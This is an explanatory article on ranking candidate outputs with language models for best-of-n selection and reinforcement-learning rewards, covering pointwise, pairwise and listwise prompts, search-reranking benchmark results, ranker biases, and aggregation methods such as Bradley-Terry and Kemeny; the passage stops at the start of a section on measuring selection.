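# Ranking Candidate Outputs with Language Models, for Selection and for Reward

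## What it means to rank outputs with a language model

Ranking outputs with a language model means asking the model to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt, or to order them from best to worst. Developers use the result to choose which response a user sees and to train the model that wrote the responses.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler, and the chatbot writes four. Letter A is polite but omits the date the boiler failed. Letter B gives the date and asks for a repair within a week. Letter C opens with a threat to sue. Letter D contains everything in B but is two pages long. A second language model reads the tenant's request and two of the letters, then picks the better letter. It does this for all six pairs. B wins three comparisons, D wins two, A wins one and C wins none. The chatbot's operator can send B to the tenant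 and discard the rest. Alternatively, the operator can use the results to train the chatbot, so that later letters are more like B and less like C.

Each of the four letters is a candidate, one of several texts that a model wrote for the same prompt. The ranker is the model that compares the candidates, and the policy is the model that wrote them. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for the part of a system that decides what to do in a given situation. Selection means using the ranking to choose which candidate to keep, without changing the policy. A reward is a number that the training program assigns to each candidate to make the policy more or less likely to write similar text again.

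Much of the literature calls the ranker an "LLM (large language model) judge", but that term is broader. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any use of a language model to evaluate something by rules, criteria or preferences, whether the result is a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. A ranker is a judge whose results put candidates in order.

The ranker can judge candidates one at a time, in pairs, or all together. In the pointwise format, it scores each candidate separately, say from 1 to 10, and sorting the scores produces the ranking. In the pairwise format, which the boiler example uses, it compares two candidates and picks one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows that. In the listwise format, it reads many candidates and writes out their order. Ranking n candidates takes n pointwise calls, n(n − 1)/2 pairwise calls if every pair is compared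 once, or a single listwise call. For sixteen candidates, that is 16, 120 or 1. The extra pairwise calls allow a finer comparison, since a ranker that scores letters B and D separately may well give both an 8. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) warns that single scores can miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Listwise ranking needs the fewest calls, but its one answer has to place every candidate correctly.

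### Selection and reward

The simplest form of selection is best-of-n. The policy generates n candidates for a prompt, with enough randomness in its sampling that they differ, and the operator uses the highest-ranked one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the procedure as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, where one samples N summaries, scores each with a model trained on human preferences, and takes the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so each new prompt needs n new candidates and a new ranking. It also can't produce an output better than the best candidate in the sample, however good the ranker is.

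Reinforcement learning moves the expense into training. The policy writes candidates, each candidate receives a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters before the next round. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with revisions up to November 2026, builds its account of the common algorithms on one form of update, which for a whole candidate comes to

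Δθ ∝ (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the candidate, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y when given x. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters θ to make y more probable. The factor in front sets the size and sign of the step, where r is the candidate's reward and b is a baseline, in the simplest case the average reward. If each boiler letter's reward is the share of comparisons it won, then B gets 1, D gets 2/3, A gets 1/3 and C gets 0, and the average is 1/2. So the update makes B and D more probable and A and C less probable, with the strongest push on B and C. After many such rounds, the policy should write a good letter at the first attempt, so no ranker is needed when the tenant asks.

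Selection and reward thus use different parts of the ranking. Best-of-n selection uses only the winner, and *EvoRS* (2026), which catalogues reward mechanisms for open-ended tasks, treats picking a winner as the top-1 special case of listwise ranking. Training uses the places of all the candidates, so confusing third and fourth place changes the update, though it would not affect selection. In both uses the ranking is relative, so the top candidate in a poor group may still be poor. Lambert notes that the preferred answer in preference data is often just the least bad one available, but that models can still learn from such pairs.

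### Why developers want a ranker

Some tasks don't need a ranker because a program can check the answer. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match. If a prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the script runs the function on a few inputs with known outputs. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it led to the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024.

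No script of this kind exists for the tenant's letter, or for an essay, a business plan or a research report. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish; a reader may prefer one poem, but neither is the right answer. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, developed for translation and summarisation, score a text by the words it shares with a reference text. Gu and colleagues note that these measures perform badly on tasks such as story generation, where two good texts may have few words in common. Most of the questions Zheng and colleagues put to chatbots had no reference answer, and they judged it extremely hard to write a rule-based program to assess the responses.

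Rubrics narrow the gap between checking an output with a program and asking a language model to judge its quality. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, and a language model decides which items a candidate satisfies. In an example that Lambert reprints, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. One item requires exactly five artifacts, which a program could almost check by counting. Another requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, so the language model must still judge quality.

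People can judge all of this, and for a long time they did, but they are slower and more expensive than language models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. The difference matters in reinforcement learning, which needs verdicts on text the policy has just written. Comparing every pair among eight candidates takes 28 verdicts for a single prompt, and training cannot continue until they arrive.

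Easily obtained verdicts are useful only if they are usually right. The main reason to expect this is Lambert's claim that it is far easier, for people and models alike, to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is plausible for letters and poems, but it does not always hold. Zheng and colleagues found an elementary mathematics question that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved when asked directly but misjudged when comparing two answers, because the answers it was shown misled it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example shows that a model able to solve a problem may still misjudge other answers to it.

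The errors also differ in kind from those of human labellers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from models has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise, because labellers' careless mistakes tend to cancel out, but it does not remove bias. If a ranker places the two-page letter higher because of its length, it will repeat that error across prompts, and collecting more verdicts from the same ranker will not correct it.

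### From human comparisons to language-model rankers

Training on comparisons is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They showed people two video clips of a system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning rewards to the behaviour in the clips. The method assumed that a larger difference in reward makes one choice more likely, much as a larger gap in chess ratings makes a win more likely. The researchers trained the system to get high rewards as predicted by the network. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a handwritten reward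 function.

The intermediate network was meant to reduce the amount of human feedback needed. The researchers called using that feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive", since the systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With the network supplying the reward, people had to comment on less than 1% of the systems' interactions. The researchers also found that comparisons were easier for people to give than absolute scores in some of the tasks, an early argument for the pairwise format.

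Researchers began applying the arrangement to language models in 2019. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so it yields a lot of training data. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and a single response and outputs one number. Once trained, the model scores each response without comparing it with others. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in the same way, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

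In late 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model instead of people to label harm when training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Their policy wrote two responses to a prompt designed to elicit something harmful. Another language model received the conversation, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. Under one principle, it had to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities the model gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the label, so the label reflected how close the choice was. They produced 182,831 comparisons this way. At Lambert's 2026 prices, that many would cost upwards of $180,000 from people and less than $2,000 from a model.

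Bai and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on the language model's verdicts, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The policy's reward came from this scalar model, not directly from the verdicts. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues named the approach "RL from AI Feedback", and the abbreviation RLAIF has since become the general term for training on preferences that a model supplies.

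In 2023, two lines of work used prompted language models directly as rankers. In one, Zheng and colleagues studied how to evaluate chatbots. They collected expert votes on answers to 80 two-part questions, and public votes from a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and chose the better reply. When GPT-4 compared the same pairs of answers, it agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result did much to make language models accepted as judges of chatbots, though it doesn't show what happens to a policy trained on their judgments.

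The same study named the errors that researchers have worked on since. Position bias is a preference for a candidate because of its position in the prompt. Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues call verbosity bias, is a preference for a longer candidate beyond what its content justifies, as when the two-page boiler letter is ranked above the short one. Self-preference, which they call self-enhancement bias, is a ranker's preference for text written by itself or its model family.

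The other line of work came from web search. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) asked a language model which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, and combined the answers into a ranking. The passages were existing documents retrieved by a keyword search, rather than text a language model had generated for the task. Qin and colleagues didn't use the rankings to train anything. In their survey of related work, they mention that other researchers use pairwise comparisons for reward modelling and for comparing generated summaries. Some later work, such as *Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation* (2025), still ranks documents for a query.

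Other papers extend the method to model outputs. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains policies on rewards from a language model and compares pointwise, pairwise and listwise verdicts. It uses the pairwise format for tasks without a checkable answer, on the grounds that these tasks benefit from relative judgments. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a prompt in which the ranker must compare the policy's answer with a high-quality reference answer and avoid position and length bias.

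Outputs lack some of what made documents in search convenient to rank. Qin and colleagues could test their rankings against relevance labels that people had already assigned to the passages, and could break ties using the order from the keyword search. Four boiler letters from the same policy come with neither labels nor an initial order. A policy in training also shifts towards whatever the ranker rewards, including its mistakes, whereas a passage in a search index doesn't change when a ranker places it low.

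## From pairwise questions to a ranking

Qin and colleagues used a language model to improve the order of the 100 passages that BM25, a keyword search program, returned for each query. Other researchers had tried pointwise and listwise prompts for this, mostly with poor results. Qin and colleagues argued that the models of 2023 could handle a question about two passages, but that both of the earlier formats were too hard for them.

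### Why scores and lists failed

In the usual pointwise prompt, the model reads the query and one passage and answers whether the passage is relevant. Many passages get the same answer, so the score also uses the probability the model gave to it:

s = 1 + p(Yes) if the answer is Yes

s = 1 − p(No) if the answer is No

A confident Yes scores close to 2 and a confident No close to 0. Another pointwise method prompts the model to write a question based on the passage, and measures the probability that it would generate the user's actual query.

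Either way, the ranking comes from comparing scores that the model produced in a hundred separate calls. This works if the scores are calibrated, which *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes as each score approximating the probability that its passage is relevant. Qin and colleagues considered calibration across different prompts very hard to achieve and more than the task needs, since a ranking only has to put the better passage higher. The formulas also need probabilities, which GPT-4 and similar commercial services did not return with their text.

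With a listwise prompt, the model receives numbered passages and returns an ordering such as "[4] > [2]". The prompt printed in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) includes reminders to rank every passage and to write nothing except the ranking. Such reminders are useful because, in earlier experiments, OpenAI's models left passages out, listed the same passage twice, or refused to rank and wrote something irrelevant. They also ranked the same passages differently when the input order or the surrounding text changed. Qin and colleagues tried a listwise prompt on FLAN-UL2, an open Google model with 20 billion parameters, and could use very few of the outputs because the model would name a single passage, list the identifiers in numerical order, or write text that a program couldn't parse.

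If a model's answer to a yes-or-no question is badly formatted, a program can ignore it and look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It can't do this for a ranked list, because twenty passages have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. When a listwise output failed, the program kept the passages in the order the keyword search had returned them, so good listwise results were partly due to that search.

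### The two-passage prompt

The pairwise prompt gives the query, followed by the question "which of the following two passages is more relevant to the query?" It then gives the two texts, labelled Passage A and Passage B, and an instruction to output one of the labels. Qin and colleagues used this wording on all nine of their test sets. In one of their examples, the query is about the best way to get clothes white. Passage A advises tourists in Puerto Rico to look for the white taxis, and Passage B explains how to stop white clothes turning yellow. The keyword search had ranked the taxi passage 50th and the laundry passage 66th, but FLAN-UL2 chose the laundry passage.

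A program can read the verdict in two ways. In generation mode, the model writes its answer and the program looks for a label in the text. In scoring mode, the program computes the probability of each label as the model's next words and picks the more probable one, so the answer is always usable. The label for the laundry passage had a probability of 99.7%. The two modes produced similar final rankings, and only about 0.02% of the written answers didn't follow the required format. The pairwise prompt therefore also works with commercial services that return only text.

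Language models are sensitive to the order of texts in a prompt, so Qin and colleagues asked every question twice, with the passages swapped the second time. If both answers name the same passage, that passage wins. If the answers conflict, the pair counts as a tie. This requires one extra call per pair. Listwise prompts have no equally simple fix, because their passages can be arranged in so many orders.

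A tie under this rule means that the ranker's verdicts in the two orders conflicted, not necessarily that the two texts are equally good. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) adopts the same rule but notes that some tied passages have different human relevance labels. The rule also ignores the sizes of the probabilities. Suppose a ranker compares boiler letters B and D, and gives B a probability of 0.9 when B comes first and 0.4 when B comes second. The verdicts conflict, so the rule declares a tie, even though the average probability of 0.65 favours B.

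*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tests this alternative with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a three-point scale that allows ties. Combining the probabilities from both orders before taking a verdict matched the correct answer for 73.1% of the pairs in RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Taking a verdict from each order and then combining the two matched 56.7%. Part of the gap probably comes from the test set, because every pair is labeled with a winner and a tie can't match that label. Combining the verdicts did slightly better when measured by squared error.

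### Three ways to combine the verdicts

The most thorough algorithm compares all pairs and counts wins. Each candidate dᵢ gets the score

sᵢ = Σ 1[dᵢ beats dⱼ] + 0.5 · Σ 1[dᵢ ties with dⱼ]

where both sums run over all other candidates dⱼ, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A win is worth a point and a tie half a point. Qin and colleagues broke equal totals by the keyword search order.

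Take the four letters to the landlord again, this time with order swaps. The ranker answers twelve questions, two for each pair:

| Pair | Choice in the first order | Choice after the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | B wins |
| A and C | A | A | A wins |
| A and D | D | D | D wins |
| B and C | B | B | B wins |
| B and D | B | D | tie |
| C and D | D | D | D wins |

B and D each have two wins and a tie, so both score 2.5. A scores 1 and C scores 0. In the earlier version of the example, without swaps, B beat D. Now they share first place and there is no search order to separate them, so the operator needs another rule, such as taking the shorter letter or choosing at random.

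The all-pairs algorithm makes the most calls of the three. A hundred passages form 4,950 pairs, which takes 9,900 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. But the calls can all run at the same time, because none depends on the answer to another.

Sorting algorithms need fewer comparisons because they infer some results from others. Qin and colleagues used heapsort, which arranges the items in a tree where each item beats the ones directly below it. It then repeatedly removes the top item and repairs the tree. For 100 passages, this takes roughly a thousand comparisons, or two thousand calls. The savings depend on the assumption that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X would beat Z, which a language model's verdicts don't always satisfy.

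The third algorithm, a sliding window, starts from an existing ranking. It compares the bottom two passages, swaps them if the ranker prefers the lower one, then moves up one place and repeats. One pass carries the best passage to the top, as in bubble sort. Ten passes should put the best ten in order, which is enough when users only look at the first page of results. One pass over 100 passages takes 99 comparisons, or 198 calls, so ten passes take at most 1,980 calls.

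A tie leaves both passages where they are, so the starting order can affect the result. Suppose the letters start in the order A, B, C, D. The first pass moves D above C, leaves B above D because they tie, and moves B above A. After a second pass, the order is B, D, A, C. If the letters start as A, D, C, B instead, the same verdicts produce D, B, A, C. Keeping the keyword search's order for tied search results is reasonable, but letters from a single policy start in an arbitrary order, so the choice between B and D is also arbitrary.

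### Results on the search benchmarks

Search researchers usually measure a ranking by NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. Human assessors first grade the passages for each query, from 0 to 3 in the main test sets here. The ranking then receives

DCG@10 = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 10

where gᵢ is the grade of the passage in position i. A passage in first place earns its full grade, while the same passage in tenth place earns less than a third of it. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives NDCG@10, here on a scale from 0 to 100. If a query has only two relevant passages, with grades 3 and 2, then placing them first and second in the wrong order gives (2 + 3/1.585) / (3 + 2/1.585), or a score of about 91.

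The main tests were TREC-DL 2019 and 2020, from two annual search competitions, with 43 and 54 queries. Keyword search alone scored 50.58 and 47.96. On the 2019 queries, FLAN-UL2 with ten sliding passes scored 72.65, against 75.59 for GPT-4 with a listwise prompt. On the 2020 queries, FLAN-UL2 with all pairs scored 70.68, against 70.56 for GPT-4, which by public estimates was about fifty times as large. The 2020 scores are too close to distinguish with so few queries, and even GPT-4's three-point lead in 2019 is uncertain. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) compared two systems on all 97 queries and reported a difference of 3.7 points, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.3.

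Comparing FLAN-UL2 with GPT-4 mixes the effect of the prompt with that of the model, but results for FLAN-UL2 alone isolate the effect of the prompt. When asked yes-or-no questions about single passages, FLAN-UL2 scored 64.61 in 2019 and 65.39 in 2020. Comparing all pairs raised those scores by about eight and five points. Smaller models also did well with the pairwise prompt. A FLAN model with 3 billion parameters scored 69.75 and 68.12, higher than the 65.80 and 62.91 that GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, scored with a listwise prompt.

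Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on seven sets from BEIR, a collection of search tests from different fields. Ten sliding passes with FLAN-UL2 averaged 53.55, compared with 51.33 for listwise GPT-3.5 and 53.34 for RankT5, a model trained on labelled search data. Heapsort did worse than the other two algorithms, averaging 49.79, perhaps because one wrong comparison during sorting can permanently misplace a passage.

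The sliding passes also beat all pairs, which averaged 52.78, with a fifth of the calls. But this lead comes entirely from one set, Touché, where the task is to find arguments on controversial questions. On Touché, keyword search scored 44.22, ten sliding passes 37.89 and all pairs 29.71. The language model made the ranking worse there, so the sliding passes, which kept more of the original order, lost less. On the other six sets, all pairs scored slightly higher on average. Touché is still difficult, and no system in *Decision Models as Rerankers* matches keyword search on it.

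Qin and colleagues tested the dependence on the starting order directly by turning the keyword ranking upside down. These are the NDCG@10 scores for the 2019 queries:

| Method | Normal order | Inverted order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, listwise | 65.80 | 32.77 |
| FLAN-UL2, all pairs | 72.42 | 72.40 |
| FLAN-UL2, one sliding pass | 57.58 | 26.04 |
| FLAN-UL2, ten sliding passes | 72.65 | 64.84 |

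Comparing all pairs lost nothing, because the starting order only breaks ties between equal totals. The listwise score halved. Qin and colleagues call ten sliding passes "quite robust", but a loss of nearly eight points is hard to reconcile with that description. The loss removes the advantage of pairwise questions over yes-or-no questions about single passages, with which FLAN-UL2 scored 64.61. If verdicts were consistent, ten passes would find the same top ten from any starting order, so the drop shows how much ties and contradictory verdicts affected the result, and how much the favourable starting order had hidden them. For candidates without a meaningful starting order, comparing all pairs is safer, and with eight candidates it takes only 56 calls.

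### Pairwise and listwise prompts with stronger models

By 2026, unusable answers to listwise prompts had become rare. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models all 100 passages at once and asked for the best and the worst. They removed those two and asked again until every passage was ranked, which took fifty calls. When an answer was unusable, they retried up to three times before falling back on the keyword ranking, which happened only 0.066 times per query on average.

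Small models still did better when they compared only a few passages at a time. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 40.1 when it chose from the whole pool, below keyword search at 49.3, but up to 54.5 when it chose the best of three passages at a time. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 71.9 and 73.3, respectively. Simple questions help most when the ranker is weak, which fits the success of the pairwise prompt in 2023.

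With strong models, the prompt format has little effect on ranking quality but greatly changes how many input tokens are used. *BlitzRank* (2026) compares formats on fourteen test sets. With GPT-4.1, the pairwise prompt averaged 56.9 and used 315,000 input tokens per query (a token is a word or part of a word). A listwise prompt over sliding groups of passages averaged 56.5 and used 54,000. In *Deal With It*, Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026) ran the listwise version with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model ordered the bottom 20 passages, then moved up the list ten passages at a time, ordering 20 at each step, and reached the top in nine calls. On the two TREC-DL sets it scored 74.6 and 73.0, compared with 74.9 and 72.4 for pairwise prompts with the same model in *BlitzRank*.

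Some recent papers don't fully reflect these results. *ListK* (2026) still describes general-purpose models as poor at listwise ranking because their training doesn't prepare them for it. *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) makes a more cautious claim, that listwise prompts usually do worse unless the model is highly capable. The 2026 measurements support the more cautious claim, but many more models are now capable enough. In the tests by Clavié and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 56.6 with sliding listwise groups, not far behind Gemini 3 Flash at 57.9. Qwen3.8-27B isn't much larger than FLAN-UL2, which could hardly produce a usable list.

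Clavié and colleagues state that models can't reliably rank hundreds of documents in one call, so a program has to split the list into groups. One quick method ranks five groups of 20 in parallel and sends the top four of each group to a final call. The result depends on how the program forms the groups. When each group held neighbouring passages from the keyword ranking, strong passages in the first group eliminated one another, and the average score was 54.9. Dealing the passages out to the groups in turn raised the average to 57.6, and random grouping raised it to 57.4. The random-group result is encouraging for ranking outputs, where random groups are the only option.

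Pointwise scoring has improved as well. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the same passages in three formats. On the 2019 queries, the model scored 73.1 with yes-or-no questions and 74.8 when it graded each passage from 0 to 3 using written definitions. It scored 51.8, barely above keyword search, when it only picked the best of all 100 passages. A single pick gives little information about the other 99 passages, so this result is stronger evidence against using one choice as a complete ranking than against comparison in general.

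Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested a decision model, a new type of model trained to return calibrated probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. Another, from Microsoft, has the highest TREC-DL scores in *Decision Models as Rerankers* (77.1 and 76.1). Other researchers have tried to calibrate ordinary models after training. *RankSteer* (2026) reports pointwise scores only slightly behind listwise ones after such a correction. For search relevance, then, the old objection to pointwise scores is now much weaker.

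| Ranker and format | TREC-DL 2019 | TREC-DL 2020 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-UL2, pointwise | 64.6 | 65.4 | Qin and colleagues |
| FLAN-UL2, all pairs | 72.4 | 70.7 | Qin and colleagues |
| GPT-4, listwise | 75.6 | 70.6 | Qin and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini, graded pointwise | 74.8 | 69.2 | Ebrahimi and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, pairwise | 74.8 | 72.3 | *BlitzRank* |
| GPT-4.1, listwise | 74.0 | 70.8 | *BlitzRank* |
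| Gemini 3 Flash, pairwise | 74.9 | 72.4 | *BlitzRank* |
| Gemini 3 Flash, listwise | 74.6 | 73.0 | Clavié and colleagues |

This may not carry over to letters and essays. Relevance grades have concrete definitions, such as whether the passage contains the exact answer, and a hundred search results differ widely, whereas candidates from one policy are often all adequate. In *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini rated research papers from 1 to 10 and gave most of them a 6 or 7. The same model graded search results well, but it could hardly separate the papers by score. It did much better when it compared them in pairs.

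### Verdicts that form a cycle

Pairwise verdicts can contradict each other even when each one stays the same after the two candidates are swapped. A ranker may place letter A above B, B above C, and C above A, so no ranking agrees with all three verdicts. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces this problem to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority voting in the eighteenth century.

*Can LLMs Rank?* cites a finding that cycles occur more often among items of similar quality. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites studies that link them to smaller models and to complex or subjective tasks. Ranking several good answers to an open-ended prompt is therefore likely to produce cycles, because the answers are close in quality and judging them is subjective.

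Counting wins still works when there are cycles, but it may leave candidates tied. In the three-letter cycle, every letter has one win and one loss, so all three tie. A cycle anywhere in the ranking matters for training, but it may be harmless for selection. If B beats every other letter, a cycle among the rest doesn't affect which one the tenant receives. If the cycle includes the best letters, the comparisons provide no clear reason to prefer one of them.

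### The Bradley-Terry model

One response is to treat verdicts as noisy evidence about an underlying quality. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each candidate i a number βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Only the difference between the two numbers matters. Equal candidates each win half the time. A difference of 1 means that the better candidate wins about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. A program finds the values that make the observed verdicts most probable, by maximising

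L(β) = Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over all comparisons, p is the model's probability that the first candidate wins, and y is 1 if it did win and 0 otherwise. Sorting the candidates by β gives the ranking. Scalar reward models usually learn from the same formula, with the network's output in place of β.

If every pair has been compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the same as the order by wins. The model is more useful when many pairs are missing. Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, B beats C in three out of four, and nobody has compared A with C. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, and under the model they multiply to 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. Beating a strong candidate also counts for more under the model than beating a weak one.

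With only a few verdicts, the calculation may not give every letter a finite β. Letter C lost all its comparisons, so lowering its β always improves the fit, and the best value is minus infinity. Programs avoid this by adding a small penalty for extreme values.

Zhang and colleagues used the model to rank 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. For each comparison, GPT-4o mini read two randomly chosen papers, wrote two sentences about the strengths and weaknesses of each, and picked one. The researchers randomized the order of the two papers instead of asking each question twice, so a preference for one position would add noise without consistently helping any particular paper.

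Zhang and colleagues then accepted the top-ranked papers in their simulation and counted how often other work had cited them. After a thousand comparisons, the selection was about as good as random acceptance, since most papers had not yet been compared with anything. Results improved steadily up to about 100,000 comparisons, or 28 per paper, and then levelled off. They report that comparing less than 2% of all possible pairs is enough for a high-quality ranking. Their complete run used three million calls, or roughly 6% of the 51 million ordered pairs, and cost about $1,350.

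The papers chosen by the ranking averaged 20.00 citations, against 19.36 for the papers the conference accepted and 8.56 for a random selection. Papers chosen by the model's scores from 1 to 10 averaged only 11.41 citations. This is strong evidence that comparisons work better than scores, at least with this model.

It is weaker evidence that the ranking identifies good papers. The ranking accepted 41% of the papers that human reviewers had accepted, but chance would give about 31%. It also favoured familiar topics and well-known institutions. Ten institutions supplied 37.2% of its top-tier papers, compared with 26.7% of those that people chose. Reputation attracts citations, so the ranking's preference for well-known institutions may explain some of its success.

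The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one scale of quality explains all the verdicts. This implies strong stochastic transitivity: if i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then i should beat k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. In the example above, A should beat C at least 75% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this condition by having language models, including the open OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b, choose between outcomes in moral dilemmas. The models violated it more than random variation would explain, even when the prompt wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

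A ranker's pairwise judgments might contradict each other if it uses different standards for different pairs, such as tone for A and B but completeness for A and C. Repeating the same questions would then confirm the contradiction instead of removing it. The fitted ranking would average over several standards, so an operator who cares about only one of them should name it in the prompt.

### Kemeny aggregation

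Kemeny aggregation chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest verdicts, without assuming an underlying scale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, apply it to candidate answers in reinforcement learning. They ask the ranker about each pair several times and penalize a ranking for each preference it contradicts by the number of votes behind that preference.

Suppose the ranker gives eight verdicts on each pair of letters. A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each letter wins one pair, so counting majority wins produces a three-way tie. The ranking A, B, C goes against one verdict in the first pair, two in the second and five in the third, for a total of 8. Every other ranking goes against at least 10. Kemeny aggregation minimizes this total, so it returns A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest majority.

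Wang and colleagues restate the same calculation as a graph problem. Each candidate is a point, and each preference is an arrow weighted by its number of votes. The task is to remove every cycle by deleting arrows, while keeping the total weight of the deleted arrows as small as possible.

Finding the best ranking by trying every order soon becomes impractical. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, eight have 40,320, and sixteen have about 21 trillion. Wang and colleagues use a faster approximation. It accepts the preference with the widest margin first, adds whatever follows from it, and continues with the next widest, discarding any preference that would create a cycle. In the example, it accepts A over B and then B over C. Together these imply A over C, so it discards the verdict for C over A. The main experiments in *RRC* combine this step with voting, so they don't isolate the effect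 of repairing cycles.

*Can LLMs Rank?* describes two other ways to handle contradictions. Rank Centrality uses a random walk between candidates, weighted by the comparison results, and ranks them by how much time the walk spends at each. Hodge decomposition separates the verdicts into a part that fits a single ranking and cyclic parts that don't. If the cyclic parts are large, no ranking will represent the verdicts well.

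### Combining several rankers

Contradictions also arise when an operator uses more than one ranker. Kemeny aggregation can combine complete rankings as well as single verdicts. Given complete rankings, it chooses the order with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to them, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) compares several rules for combining models' rankings of other models. The Kemeny rule agreed best with human rankings, and combined rankings agreed with people better than individual models' rankings did.

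The rule gives every ranker the same weight, though some are more reliable than others. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number γₖ for each ranker k to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(ranker k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Here sᵢ takes the place of βᵢ. A ranker with a large γ detects small differences in quality, while one with γ near zero chooses almost at random. The program estimates γ and the quality scores together from the verdicts, without human labels. In simulations with rankers of unequal reliability, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model produced biased scores. As the number of comparisons grew, its confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong values, while the extended model's intervals stayed accurate.

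This protects against noisy rankers, but not against an error that most rankers share. The value of γ measures how closely a ranker follows the quality order that the verdicts jointly imply, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of correctness. If most rankers on a panel ranked longer letters higher, the model could give the least weight to the one that didn't.

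## Choosing the best of several outputs

To choose among the four letters to the landlord, a ranker has to detect how they differ. Developers usually test a ranker by collecting outputs for many prompts and computing the correlation between its scores and trusted quality labels across the whole collection. Suppose the collection also contains four poor sonnets in Faroese. A ranker that gives every letter 90 and every sonnet 20 will show a strong correlation, because the letters are better than the sonnets. But no user has to choose between a letter and a sonnet, and within each group of four this ranker's choice is random.

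### Measuring selection

Within-prompt correlation leaves out differences between prompts. It is the correlation between candidates' scores and their quality labels after subtracting each prompt's average from both. The ranker above gets no credit because this subtraction reduces all its scores to zero.

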